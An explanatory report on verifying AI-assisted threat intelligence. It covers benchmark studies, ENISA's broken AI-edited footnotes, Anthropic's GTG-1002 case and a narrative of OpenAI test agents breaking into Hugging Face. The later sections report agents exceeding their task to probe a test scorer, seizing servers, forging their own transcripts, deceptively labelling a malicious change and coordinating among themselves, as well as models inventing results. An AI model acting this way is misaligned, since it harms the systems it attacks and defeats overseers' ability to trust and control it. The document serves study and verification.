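Mezzi and colleagues tried two common remedies. They put worked examples in the prompt, and they fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 70% of the dataset, leaving about 105 reports for testing. Worked examples helped with the flaws but lowered Gemini's and Mistral's precision on group names from 89% to 82%, a drop that could be chance with so few reports. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o's precision on group names from 87% to 68%, a drop too large to be chance, but raised Gemini's precision on attack vectors from 68% to 89%. The fine-tuning results need some caution because the published scores for GPT-4o and Mistral are identical for all four items, which is unlikely for two separately trained models and may be a copying error.

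The paper measured consistency by giving each model the same input ten times, with settings meant to make its output as repeatable as possible, and calculating an interval for its average score. For extraction, the intervals were at most two percentage points wide. The scores were steadier than the paper's conclusion suggests, but the average can hide changes that matter to a team. If a model finds the right flaw in one report but not in another on Monday, and does the reverse on Tuesday, its score is the same on both days.

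The models did much worse when describing a group from only its name and a short description, without a report to read. They gave the right country 70% to 78% of the time, but named at most 17% of the flaws the group had exploited. Gemini and Mistral identified the type of group, such as criminal or state-backed, only 2% of the time. Random guessing among a few types would do better, so the models' categories may have differed from the dataset's.

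To measure calibration, Mezzi and colleagues took GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers. They computed the expected calibration error, which sorts answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. GPT-4o scored 0.16 for groups, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for flaws. The measure does not show whether confidence was too high or too low, but the paper concludes that the model was overconfident. GPT-4o got about 72% of campaigns right, so if the whole gap was overconfidence, its average confidence for campaigns was about 97%. Fine-tuning raised the error for campaigns to 0.48. A program that automatically accepted every answer above some confidence level would therefore let many wrong ones through.

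All three models date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The test is still a good template for evaluating newer models because it uses whole reports and measures both false positives and false negatives.

### A model in the analysts' workflow

Extracting four facts is a small part of an analyst's job. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Microsoft, built the *CyberThreat-Eval* test from the daily work of professional threat analysts. It has three stages: triaging incoming articles, searching for further material, and drafting a report. They tested GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and two fine-tuned models, so this newer study is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

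In triage, the models had to decide which of 488 articles deserved further work. The published recall figures imply that experts had accepted 99 of them. GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, accepted 273 articles, including 98 of the 99. Nearly two-thirds of the articles it accepted were irrelevant, while only one of the 215 it rejected was relevant, so its acceptance was weak evidence and its rejection was much more useful. When it read the full articles, GPT-4o was less selective and accepted 326, including all 99 relevant ones.

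During the search stage, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages per incident that another language model judged to contain new information. The second model did not have to check whether the information was true, so a page with a false claim could count as a success.

Drafting produced the widest range of results. GPT-4o extracted indicators of compromise with 82% precision and o3-mini with 85%. In one case, a model found a long string of letters and digits in an article and reported it as a malicious file's fingerprint, but it was a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of a program's source code. The indicator looked right because the string was genuine and appeared in the article. An analyst who searched her network for it would have found nothing and might have concluded that the attackers had not been there.

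The models did poorly at matching attackers' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. GPT-4o had 28% precision and 23% recall, and o3-mini had 35% and 18%. Two experts may reasonably choose different techniques for the same behaviour, so some of these errors are probably less serious than a false fingerprint.

The models were better at explaining how an attack happened than at identifying who was behind it. On a five-point scale for accuracy, o3-mini scored 4.6 for causes and 3.7 for attackers. GPT-4o gave these scores after experts had twice refined its instructions and agreed with more than 95% of its judgements on about 100 articles. The figure for attackers is doubtful because o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o differ by no more than 0.001 points on any of the six measures of quality, so one model's results may have been reported for both by mistake.

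Chen and colleagues also describe an agent that drafts reports, checks technical details against outside databases and learns from experts' corrections. They write that it improved the precision of indicators by 26 percentage points, but their table shows gains of only about 2 to 5 points. One of the databases is VirusTotal, which they treat as a source of ground truth. Checking it can catch an invented fingerprint, but the 3CX case shows that a file can be malicious even when VirusTotal reports nothing against it.

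The agent did find things that people had missed. An expert reviewing a report on hacked MikroTik routers was impressed by its point that many of the routers had shipped with an administrator account and a blank password. He had read several articles about the attacks without noticing this. A reader who checks only for errors would overlook this benefit.

The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) concludes from this test that no model could draft complex attributions to a standard analysts would accept. It contrasts this with a study in which GPT-4o beat human experts on structured questions about security. Both results can be true because a model may define a named attack technique correctly and still fail to recognise it in a rambling account of an intrusion. A buyer should therefore ask which of these abilities the seller has tested.

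### Misleading details, conflicting sources and new threats

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such errors. They tested fifteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and several specialised for security. The tasks ranged from identifying the group behind an attack to recommending a patch.

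The researchers sorted the failures into three types. In the first, a model mistakes a coincidence for a connection. For example, when a threat report cited PrintNightmare, one of many flaws listed in a monthly Microsoft security bulletin, GPT-5 wrongly inferred that the attackers had exploited every flaw in the bulletin. Attackers can cause the same error on purpose by reusing a domain or tool that analysts associate with somebody else.

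The second type comes from sources that disagree. After the Hafnium attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories claimed that patching fully solved the problem. Others warned that patching would not remove web shells, small programs that intruders might have left behind to get back in. A model that relied on the first group gave false reassurance.

In the third type of error, the model relies on familiar patterns when a case is new. The 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer product, spread from one supplier to many of its customers, but a model underestimated the damage because it treated the attack as a typical one on a single victim. In an error of the second type, a model attributed the same attack to a group called Silence because of a downloader in early reports, although later evidence pointed to the Cl0p group.

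Meng and colleagues then tried to fix these problems in two ways. They selected and organised the model's sources better before it answered, for example by sorting them by date and removing near-copies. They also gave it stricter instructions, such as to quote evidence for each claim and to admit when the evidence was insufficient. The table gives the share of cases with each problem for the general-purpose models.

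| Problem | No fix | Better sources | Stricter instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details taken for causes | 14% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Old evidence contradicts new | 18% | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| Reports disagree | 25% | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Training data favours some regions or languages | 23% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| Attack follows an unfamiliar pattern | 22% | 20% | 11% | 8% |

Sorting the sources helped most with contradictions, as expected. Instructions worked better for unfamiliar attacks, though some of that improvement may come from the model declining to answer. Saying "I don't know" is safer than giving a wrong name, but it leaves the work to the analyst.

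These percentages are approximate. Because there were so many cases, people inspected fewer than 2% of them at each stage of the sorting, and four language models classified most of the failures. For the specialised models, the paper also reports that spurious connections affected 12% of cases overall but that one kind alone affected 18%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The ranking of the problems, and which kind of fix helps with each, are probably more reliable than any single figure.

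### Which weaknesses remain in 2026

None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026, so applying their results to current models takes some guesswork. Current models are most likely better at basic reading and explanation. The reasoning model o3-mini already explained the causes of attacks much more accurately than GPT-4o, which scored 3.5 out of 5. A 3,000-word report is also short for a current model, so mistakes caused only by losing track of the report's main subject should be rarer.

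Conflicting reports and new threats are likely to remain difficult as models improve, partly because the evidence can be inconclusive or missing. If two companies disagree about whether a patch works, a better model may detect the disagreement but cannot resolve it from their statements alone. A newer model has been trained on information about more past attacks, but it still has to search for information about this week's, which won't help if nobody has published any.

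The 2026 triage tests in the previous section give direct evidence that two weaknesses remain. CrowdStrike's reasoning model was still overconfident, as GPT-4o was in the test by Mezzi and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on alerts from a SOC whose local habits it didn't know. Meng and colleagues had listed missing knowledge of the local network as one cause of failure.

Invented evidence is harder to generalize about, because only some of the models in Elastic's test claimed results they had not looked up. A SOC can catch such claims by checking the record of the model's searches, but a reader who has only the finished report has to start from the footnotes.

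### ENISA's faulty footnotes

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports in October and November 2025 with source links that didn't work. Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer of the Institute for Internet Security at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, reviewed the reports. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which relays an investigation by the magazine Der Spiegel, the researchers grew suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive, so they tried the links. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong.

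A dead link is weak evidence that a language model was involved, because websites often move their pages. The names in some addresses were better evidence. One address, supposedly for a Microsoft page about the Russian hacking group APT29, contained that name. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard and tends to use its own names in its addresses. For example, a genuine Microsoft address in the October report contains "citrine-sleet", the company's name for a North Korean group. Someone who copied the address from a browser is unlikely to have changed the name, but a language model making up a plausible address could easily have used the more common one.

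ENISA took responsibility for "deficiencies" when Der Spiegel asked. It said that human errors had occurred and that AI had been allowed to make "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* adds that neither report disclosed the use of AI.

ENISA's explanation is possible, because a model asked only to tidy footnotes may change the web addresses as well as the punctuation. But the same errors could appear if a model had drafted whole passages and supplied the sources itself, so the broken links alone don't reveal which happened. Earlier drafts could, because they would show whether the footnotes had working links before the revision. Until someone outside the agency has seen those drafts, there is only ENISA's word for how much the AI did.

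The October report is *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025). The corrected version of January 2026 ends with a log of two changes, one from December and one from January, both described as "References edited". ENISA doesn't list the references in the log, explain what was wrong with them or mention AI, so a reader who used the original version has to compare the footnotes one by one to find what changed. The log also contains no changes to the findings, which would be reasonable if ENISA found a genuine source for every claim, but the log doesn't show whether it did.

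Some of the report's statements depend on their footnotes more than others. Its statistics come from 4,875 incidents that ENISA's analysts collected, mainly from public sources, and a broken link in a later chapter does not change them. But when the report attributes an attack to a country, it relies entirely on national authorities and trusted companies, "all referenced accordingly". The footnote leads to the only evidence for these attributions, so a reader who cannot open it cannot check them.

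### How the errors got past ENISA's own rules

In August 2025, two months before the first report, ENISA (2025) updated its methodology for such work. Its first principle is accuracy. Analysts must score the quality of their sources and grade each one in the Admiralty code when they collect it. Before publication, a report must go through internal review, an expert group, management approval and proofreading. Boutemeur and colleagues thank three outside groups, including the network of national incident response teams, for their "feedback and validation".

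These rules are sensible, but none requires anyone to open the links in the finished text. Analysts grade sources when they collect them, so an invented source, which nobody collected, is never graded. ENISA could close this gap by requiring every footnote to match a graded entry in its collection. A program could check this and reject any address without an entry.

The order of the steps may have been another weakness. In ENISA's methodology, "final edits" come after the reviews and just before publication. If the AI made its revisions at that point, every reviewer could have checked the footnotes carefully and never have seen the false ones. Public accounts don't establish when it made them. Either way, it would be safer to check the links last, on the exact file that will go on the website.

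Dietrich told Der Spiegel, "All it would have taken was one click." One click would have exposed any particular bad footnote, but a reviewer choosing at random had only a 5% chance of picking a bad one and would have needed to try 53 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Opening all 492 would have taken about four hours at half a minute each, and a program could have tried every address in minutes.

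The methodology still involves a lot of manual work, and ENISA writes that machines could do most of it, including cross-checking sources. The footnotes are a reason to automate that check before any writing. A link checker is a simple program that follows fixed rules, and its mistakes, such as reporting a page as missing when the site was briefly down, are easy to correct.

### A real source and a true finding

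Whether a cited source exists is a separate question from whether the finding is true. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The finding is true | The finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists and supports it | A company correctly reports an attack it investigated | An early report blames the wrong group |
| The source exists but doesn't support it | An article describes the attack but leaves out the date attributed to it | An article contains a commit ID, and a model reports it as a malicious file |
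| The source doesn't exist | A correct statement about APT29 cites an invented Microsoft address | A model makes up both the attack and the source |

A missing source leaves a finding unsupported but doesn't show that it's false. A reader who discovers that the Microsoft link doesn't work should go back to what she believed about APT29 before she read the sentence. She should also trust the other footnotes less, because the same person or program probably prepared them.

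A working link can mislead readers more easily than a broken one, because the page it opens may not support the sentence that cites it. The researchers' test found 26 bad footnotes, but checking the other 466 requires reading each page and comparing it with the claim. That may take ten minutes per footnote instead of half a minute, so the whole job would take about two working weeks. A language model can do a first pass by finding the passage that seems to support each claim, provided a person then reads that passage on the original page.

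An accurate quotation doesn't show that the quoted claim is true. Boutemeur and colleagues write that AI-supported phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware, reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. A working footnote can confirm that somebody published this figure. To decide whether to believe it, a reader needs to know whose messages they counted and how they identified the use of AI.

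### Checking one sentence

Suppose a report contains this invented sentence, with a footnote to a Microsoft page: "In March 2026, the Russian group APT29 used the domain portal-login.example to steal email passwords from three European ministries." An analyst could check it in six steps. Her findings below are also invented.

1. She separates the claims. The domain was malicious, it was in use in March, it collected email passwords, APT29 controlled it, and the victims were three ministries. The footnote adds the claim that Microsoft reported all of this.

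2. She opens the source. The link fails, so she searches Microsoft's website for the domain and for the company's own name for the group, Midnight Blizzard. She finds a page about the attacks at a different address. Had she found nothing, she would have tried a web archive and written to the report's authors. Until they replied, she would have treated the sentence as having no source.

3. She compares the page with the sentence. Microsoft attributes several domains to Midnight Blizzard, but portal-login.example is in a separate list of domains from similar attacks by unknown groups. The page refers to "government organisations in Europe" and gives no number. Whoever wrote the sentence has connected two things because they appeared on the same page, as GPT-5 did with the flaws in the security bulletin.

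4. She checks the indicator without relying on the report or on Microsoft. It has the form of a domain name, so it isn't a mislabelled file or commit ID. She opens it on an isolated machine and sees a copy of a common email login page. Her organisation's own logs show that two employees visited it on 12 March. Three public blocklists include the domain, but all of them added it the day after Microsoft's page appeared, so she gives them little weight.

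5. She looks for separate evidence of who was responsible. A national agency or another company might have investigated the same domain with its own data. She finds only two news articles, both of which cite the report she is checking. As a further test, she asks whether the attribution would still seem convincing if the victims were hotels. Meng and colleagues use a similar test on models: they change details that should not matter, such as the date or the victims' industry, and see whether the answer changes. Here little remains of the case against APT29 once the ministries are removed, since other groups also copy login pages.

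6. She decides what to do about each claim. She blocks the domain and has the two employees change their passwords, which costs little and doesn't depend on who the attackers were. She leaves APT29 out of her briefing for the director, who might otherwise tell a minister that Russia had attacked the organisation.

She passes on a shorter, less exciting sentence: "In March 2026, unknown attackers used portal-login.example to collect email passwords, and two of our employees visited the site." She then reopens the Microsoft page and adds its address.

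## Two intrusions reported by AI companies, and what outsiders could confirm

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude language models to break into several organisations. The analyst in the last example could look for a suspicious domain in her own logs, but this report gave its readers no domain to look for. Eight months after that report, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

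Investigators of both intrusions had more data than people could read and gave much of the work to language models, so the models' mistakes may have entered both sets of findings. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held records of the same attack and could compare them, while Anthropic published its account alone.

### GTG-1002, the campaign Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. The hackers, whom it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic wrote that it had confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords. Anthropic believes this was the first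 documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention.

The published evidence consists of a diagram, a description of six phases and two examples of how Claude and the hackers divided the work. In one example, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spends 5 to 20 minutes. By those figures, people contributed 1% to 14% of the time, but Anthropic puts their share of "total effort" at 10% to 20%. It doesn't define effort, so Claude's 80% to 90% may be a share of commands, hours or something else.

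The report names no victims and doesn't explain why Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. Security researchers also complained that it contains no indicators of compromise. Without these indicators, other defenders could not search their own logs for the group or use those logs to check Anthropic's account.

Anthropic gives no reason in the report for leaving the indicators out, although its description of the attack suggests one. The hackers relied mostly on common open-source tools that legitimate testers also use, so fingerprints of those tools would have set off many false alarms. But they also used callbacks, in which a compromised machine contacts a server to show that an exploit worked. The addresses of those servers would have been worth publishing, even if defenders could only have used them to search old logs. Anthropic did notify the authorities, industry partners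 and affected organisations, so some defenders may have received indicators privately.

### When the attacker's own records are wrong

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work, and some discoveries it called important were public information. The hackers therefore had to check all of its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

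Anthropic's analysts faced the same difficulty because they could see only what passed through Claude. Their record of the campaign therefore contained Claude's false claims along with the true ones. If Claude reported logging in to a database, somebody had to check whether it had, ideally by asking the database's owner. Anthropic doesn't say how it validated the successful break-ins.

Anthropic's threat intelligence team also used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data. The report doesn't specify which findings came from that analysis or how often people had to correct them. Readers therefore can't estimate how many of Claude's mistakes remain in the report, though the findings may still be correct.

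Anthropic's claims are easier to believe when they don't serve its interests. It had little to gain from inventing a story in which spies used its product, or from saying that Claude made up passwords. But the words "first" and "unprecedented" make Claude sound powerful, and Anthropic ends the report by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence, which it sells.

Public confirmation from anyone other than Anthropic is hard to find. Malpedia, a malware library run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, has an entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that lists Anthropic as the only author. Malpedia tags a related report, which Anthropic published in September 2026, with 37 groups, but GTG-1002 is not one of them. The original claims would rate about a 3, "possibly true", in the Admiralty code. The attack on Hugging Face has since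 made it more plausible that AI agents could run such a campaign, but it is not evidence that GTG-1002 used them to run one.

### How Hugging Face noticed its intruders

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage security data from its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the intrusion because this triage produced several signals that fitted together. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was running on its own computers. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system has to exploit flaws in software, and had gone to Hugging Face for material that might help them pass.

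The times and counts below come from OpenAI's August technical report and from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July.

- **Thursday 9 July, 02:28 UTC.** The first action that Hugging Face later recovered. The agents are preparing outside its network.
- **Saturday 11 July.** The agents obtain credentials from Hugging Face's servers and start to run their own commands there. This is the busiest day, with 7,677 of about 17,600 recovered actions.
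- **Sunday 12 July.** The agents have administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that work together.
- **Monday 13 July, 14:14 UTC.** The last recovered action, after Hugging Face's security team cuts off network access.
- **Thursday 16 July.** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

The agents therefore had about two days between their first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the cut-off. The company's disclosure dates the detection only to "earlier this week", so staff probably took over on the Monday. Its software had picked up the attack sooner. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), another summary of the July report, says that an AI security agent combined the signals correctly, but the system rated them too low to call anyone.

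noze gives a slightly different explanation, that nobody connected the signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face's disclosure fits ZenML's version better, since it credits the combined signals with revealing the intrusion. The company has also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

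The delay mattered because OpenAI estimates that the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single compromised process to control of machines in several clusters. The published tests of language-model triage counted an attack as caught once the model escalated it, but at Hugging Face the alert also had to wake somebody up. A single detection also doesn't show how well the pipeline works in general.

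### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network on 27 June. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages on a shared server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

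On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

The detector was right to raise the June alert, and the responders correctly identified the organisation's own test as the cause. They then assumed the activity was harmless because they recognised its cause, which is an easy mistake to make when triaging alerts from an internal test.

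### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had logs from both sides of the attack. While expelling the agents, its staff retrieved logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. These recorded the agents' commands, and Hugging Face's own logs recorded what reached its systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of how it matched the two sets of logs and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related steps.

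Language models did much of this work. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the whole log to build the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face had first tried commercial models that run on their developers' servers. The developers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's, and noze names them as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

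The recovery of the stolen secrets is much easier to trust than some other parts of the reconstruction. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they took, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. With GLM-5.2's help, Hugging Face worked out the encoding and recovered the rest. A decoding mistake would be fairly obvious, because a wrong key produces gibberish and the company knows which credentials it has issued.

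Hugging Face compared its published software files with their expected fingerprints to find out whether the agents had tampered with them. It used records of network traffic to rule out bulk copying from an internal database. Neither check depended on a language model's judgement, but the company did rely on one to separate real damage from decoys, and its disclosure includes no error rate for that step. Outside forensic specialists were still investigating when the company published the disclosure.

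The match with Hugging Face's own logs matters most, because an AI attacker's records can be false. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an AI-driven attack. If a recovered log has an entry about an agent reading a secret, Hugging Face can check its own server records to see whether that happened. Anthropic would have needed the victims' help to check Claude's claims this way.

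### How OpenAI's records matched Hugging Face's

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping material. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

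Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the cancelled credentials as the moment OpenAI found out. OpenAI is more cautious in its report, saying only that they made a connection "possible". That caution seems right, because the agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them. The server name and the storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence.

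Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the odds that OpenAI's agents were responsible started at 1 to 100. If an unrelated attacker would have held the same credentials one time in ten, the credentials raise the odds to 1 to 10. If an unrelated attacker would have left the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's records one time in 1,000, the name raises the odds further, to 100 to 1.

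Security incidents rarely get stronger corroboration than this. Each company had collected its records before it knew that both sets concerned the same event. Their interests also differed, since Hugging Face wanted to find its attacker and OpenAI had every reason to hope that the attacker was somebody else. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

The details of the exchange come from OpenAI's report, but Hugging Face accepted the conclusion in its own report of 27 July. Hugging Face referred readers to OpenAI's statement for what had happened inside OpenAI, so its report was not a second source for those events.

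A third company, JFrog, whose software ran on the shared server, has confirmed one small part of the account, that the software had flaws. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) found that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight of them. A company is unlikely to announce flaws that its product doesn't have. The notes do not show that agents exploited those flaws in July.

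### The August reports

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The report is 37 pages long and the review is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI could use its own system logs, the records of its agents, and what Hugging Face had told it. It reported that agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its approval is weaker evidence than a separate report would be. The admissions about June and early July are probably the most reliable part, because they make OpenAI look careless.

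METR and Redwood each posted the review on their websites, but it is one investigation by three people. Counting it twice would repeat the mistake of trusting two domain lists with the same misspelling. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their two main sources:

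- more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other on the shared server
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning the agents had written out

All of this came from OpenAI. The reviewers could ask for more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. To test whether the collection of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test would have exposed missing transcripts, but not an event that was missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

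OpenAI also limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, and it could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but received free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The reviewers say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except in places marked in the text. They changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft. They also admit that their worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls.

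Such candour is reassuring, and so is the fact that the findings were inconvenient for OpenAI. About 700 agents joined the attack, many after recognising that it was outside their task. Ajeya Cotra, one of the reviewers, was blunter in her own article for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she called the incident "a major warning shot".

The review can't confirm OpenAI's account of how it detected the agents and linked them to Hugging Face, because those events came after 13 July. The reviewers also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. OpenAI had used the reviewers' work for its own report, which partly explains any agreement between the two about the agents' behaviour.

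### A suspect among the investigators

The transcripts were far too long for the three reviewers to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

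The reviewers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, at least on a sample of the transcripts. Hugging Face did use another developer's model, GLM-5.2, but only because the first models refused the job. OpenAI's safety filters also interfered with the reviewers' work until OpenAI switched them off.

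The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. The reviewers might have missed a more skilful fake, but an agent that altered its own transcript in OpenAI's system would not have changed the logs at Hugging Face.

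### Where the records agree

The two sides' records match on the main dates. The reviewers found that messages between agents peaked on 11 July, the same day as 44% of the actions Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI's transcripts also support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July.

Hugging Face and the reviewers disagree about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The reviewers, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. The reviewers had better evidence on this point, but they had seen much of it through summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the motive is less certain than the dates.

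| Claim | Whose records support it | Check by another party |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state-sponsored group ran GTG-1002 | Anthropic's, unpublished | None known |
| Claude did 80% to 90% of the work | Anthropic's, with no stated way of counting | None known |
| Claude exaggerated or invented results | Anthropic's | None known, but the claim doesn't flatter Claude |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Both companies' | Credentials, a server name and a storage account match |
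| Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July | Both companies' | METR and Redwood compared the date with the transcripts |
| Agents reached only five customer datasets | Hugging Face's | Partial, from OpenAI's account of what the agents took |
| About 700 agents took part | OpenAI's | METR and Redwood counted them in data that OpenAI supplied |
| OpenAI staff let the June test run continue | OpenAI's | None known, but the admission is costly |

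The claim about five datasets rests mainly on Hugging Face's own word, and a company that has lost customers' data has a reason to report a low number. The owners of other private datasets would have the strongest interest in disproving the claim, but they would need access to Hugging Face's logs.

The difference between the two cases is partly luck. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that publishes a lot about itself, while the victims of GTG-1002 have reasons to stay silent, especially the government agencies. Anthropic could still have asked one victim to confirm a date or a stolen account without naming the victim. It could also have let outside researchers read a sample of the hackers' sessions with Claude, as OpenAI later did with its agents' transcripts.

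## AI-found software flaws: Project Glasswing and curl

A claim that a program has a flaw is easier to confirm than an account of an intrusion, because anyone with a copy of the program can test the claim. But each test takes a person's time, and language models now produce these claims much faster than people can test them.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations search their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model the company had not released to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The maintainers who look after these projects are often volunteers, and they usually decide whether a reported flaw matters because they know what the software is supposed to do. The maintainers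 of curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, have published unusually detailed verdicts on what AI systems report to them.

### How a maintainer checks a report

A bug is any mistake in a program, while a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm. Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and other posts on his blog, describes how the curl team, which he leads, tells them apart. The work has four steps:

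1. The maintainers reproduce the problem. A good report includes a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the flaw on their own machines.
2. They judge whether an attacker could reach it. Strange behaviour that the documentation already warns about usually isn't a vulnerability.
3. They rate its severity. curl uses four levels: LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and CRITICAL.
4. They fix it, turn the reproducer into a permanent test, work out which versions have the flaw and publish an advisory with a CVE number.

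curl's worst flaw in a long time, CVE-2026-92392, went through all four. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September 2026, having found it with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for scanning open-source projects. When curl uploads a file, a malicious server can break off the transfer in a way that leaves curl using a piece of memory it has already given up. Data from the server can end up in that memory, and curl may then run it as code.

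The report came with a complete environment in which the maintainers could watch this happen, and they confirmed the flaw within hours. An attack would be difficult, though, because the victim has to upload a file of about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, the attacker has to know how the victim's machine arranges its memory, and there is room for only about 23 bytes of hostile data. A failed attempt would most likely just crash curl. The team therefore rated the flaw HIGH rather than CRITICAL. It shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to ship the fix on 14 October.

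Reproduction lets a maintainer believe a report without knowing anything about its source. Most people who report a flaw to curl have never done so before, and many use pseudonyms, so they start at F, "cannot be judged", in the Admiralty code. If the reproducer works, the report becomes an F1, but this shows only that the problem exists. The second and third steps still require judgement, and most of the disagreement over Anthropic's figures comes from them.

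### How curl's reports improved

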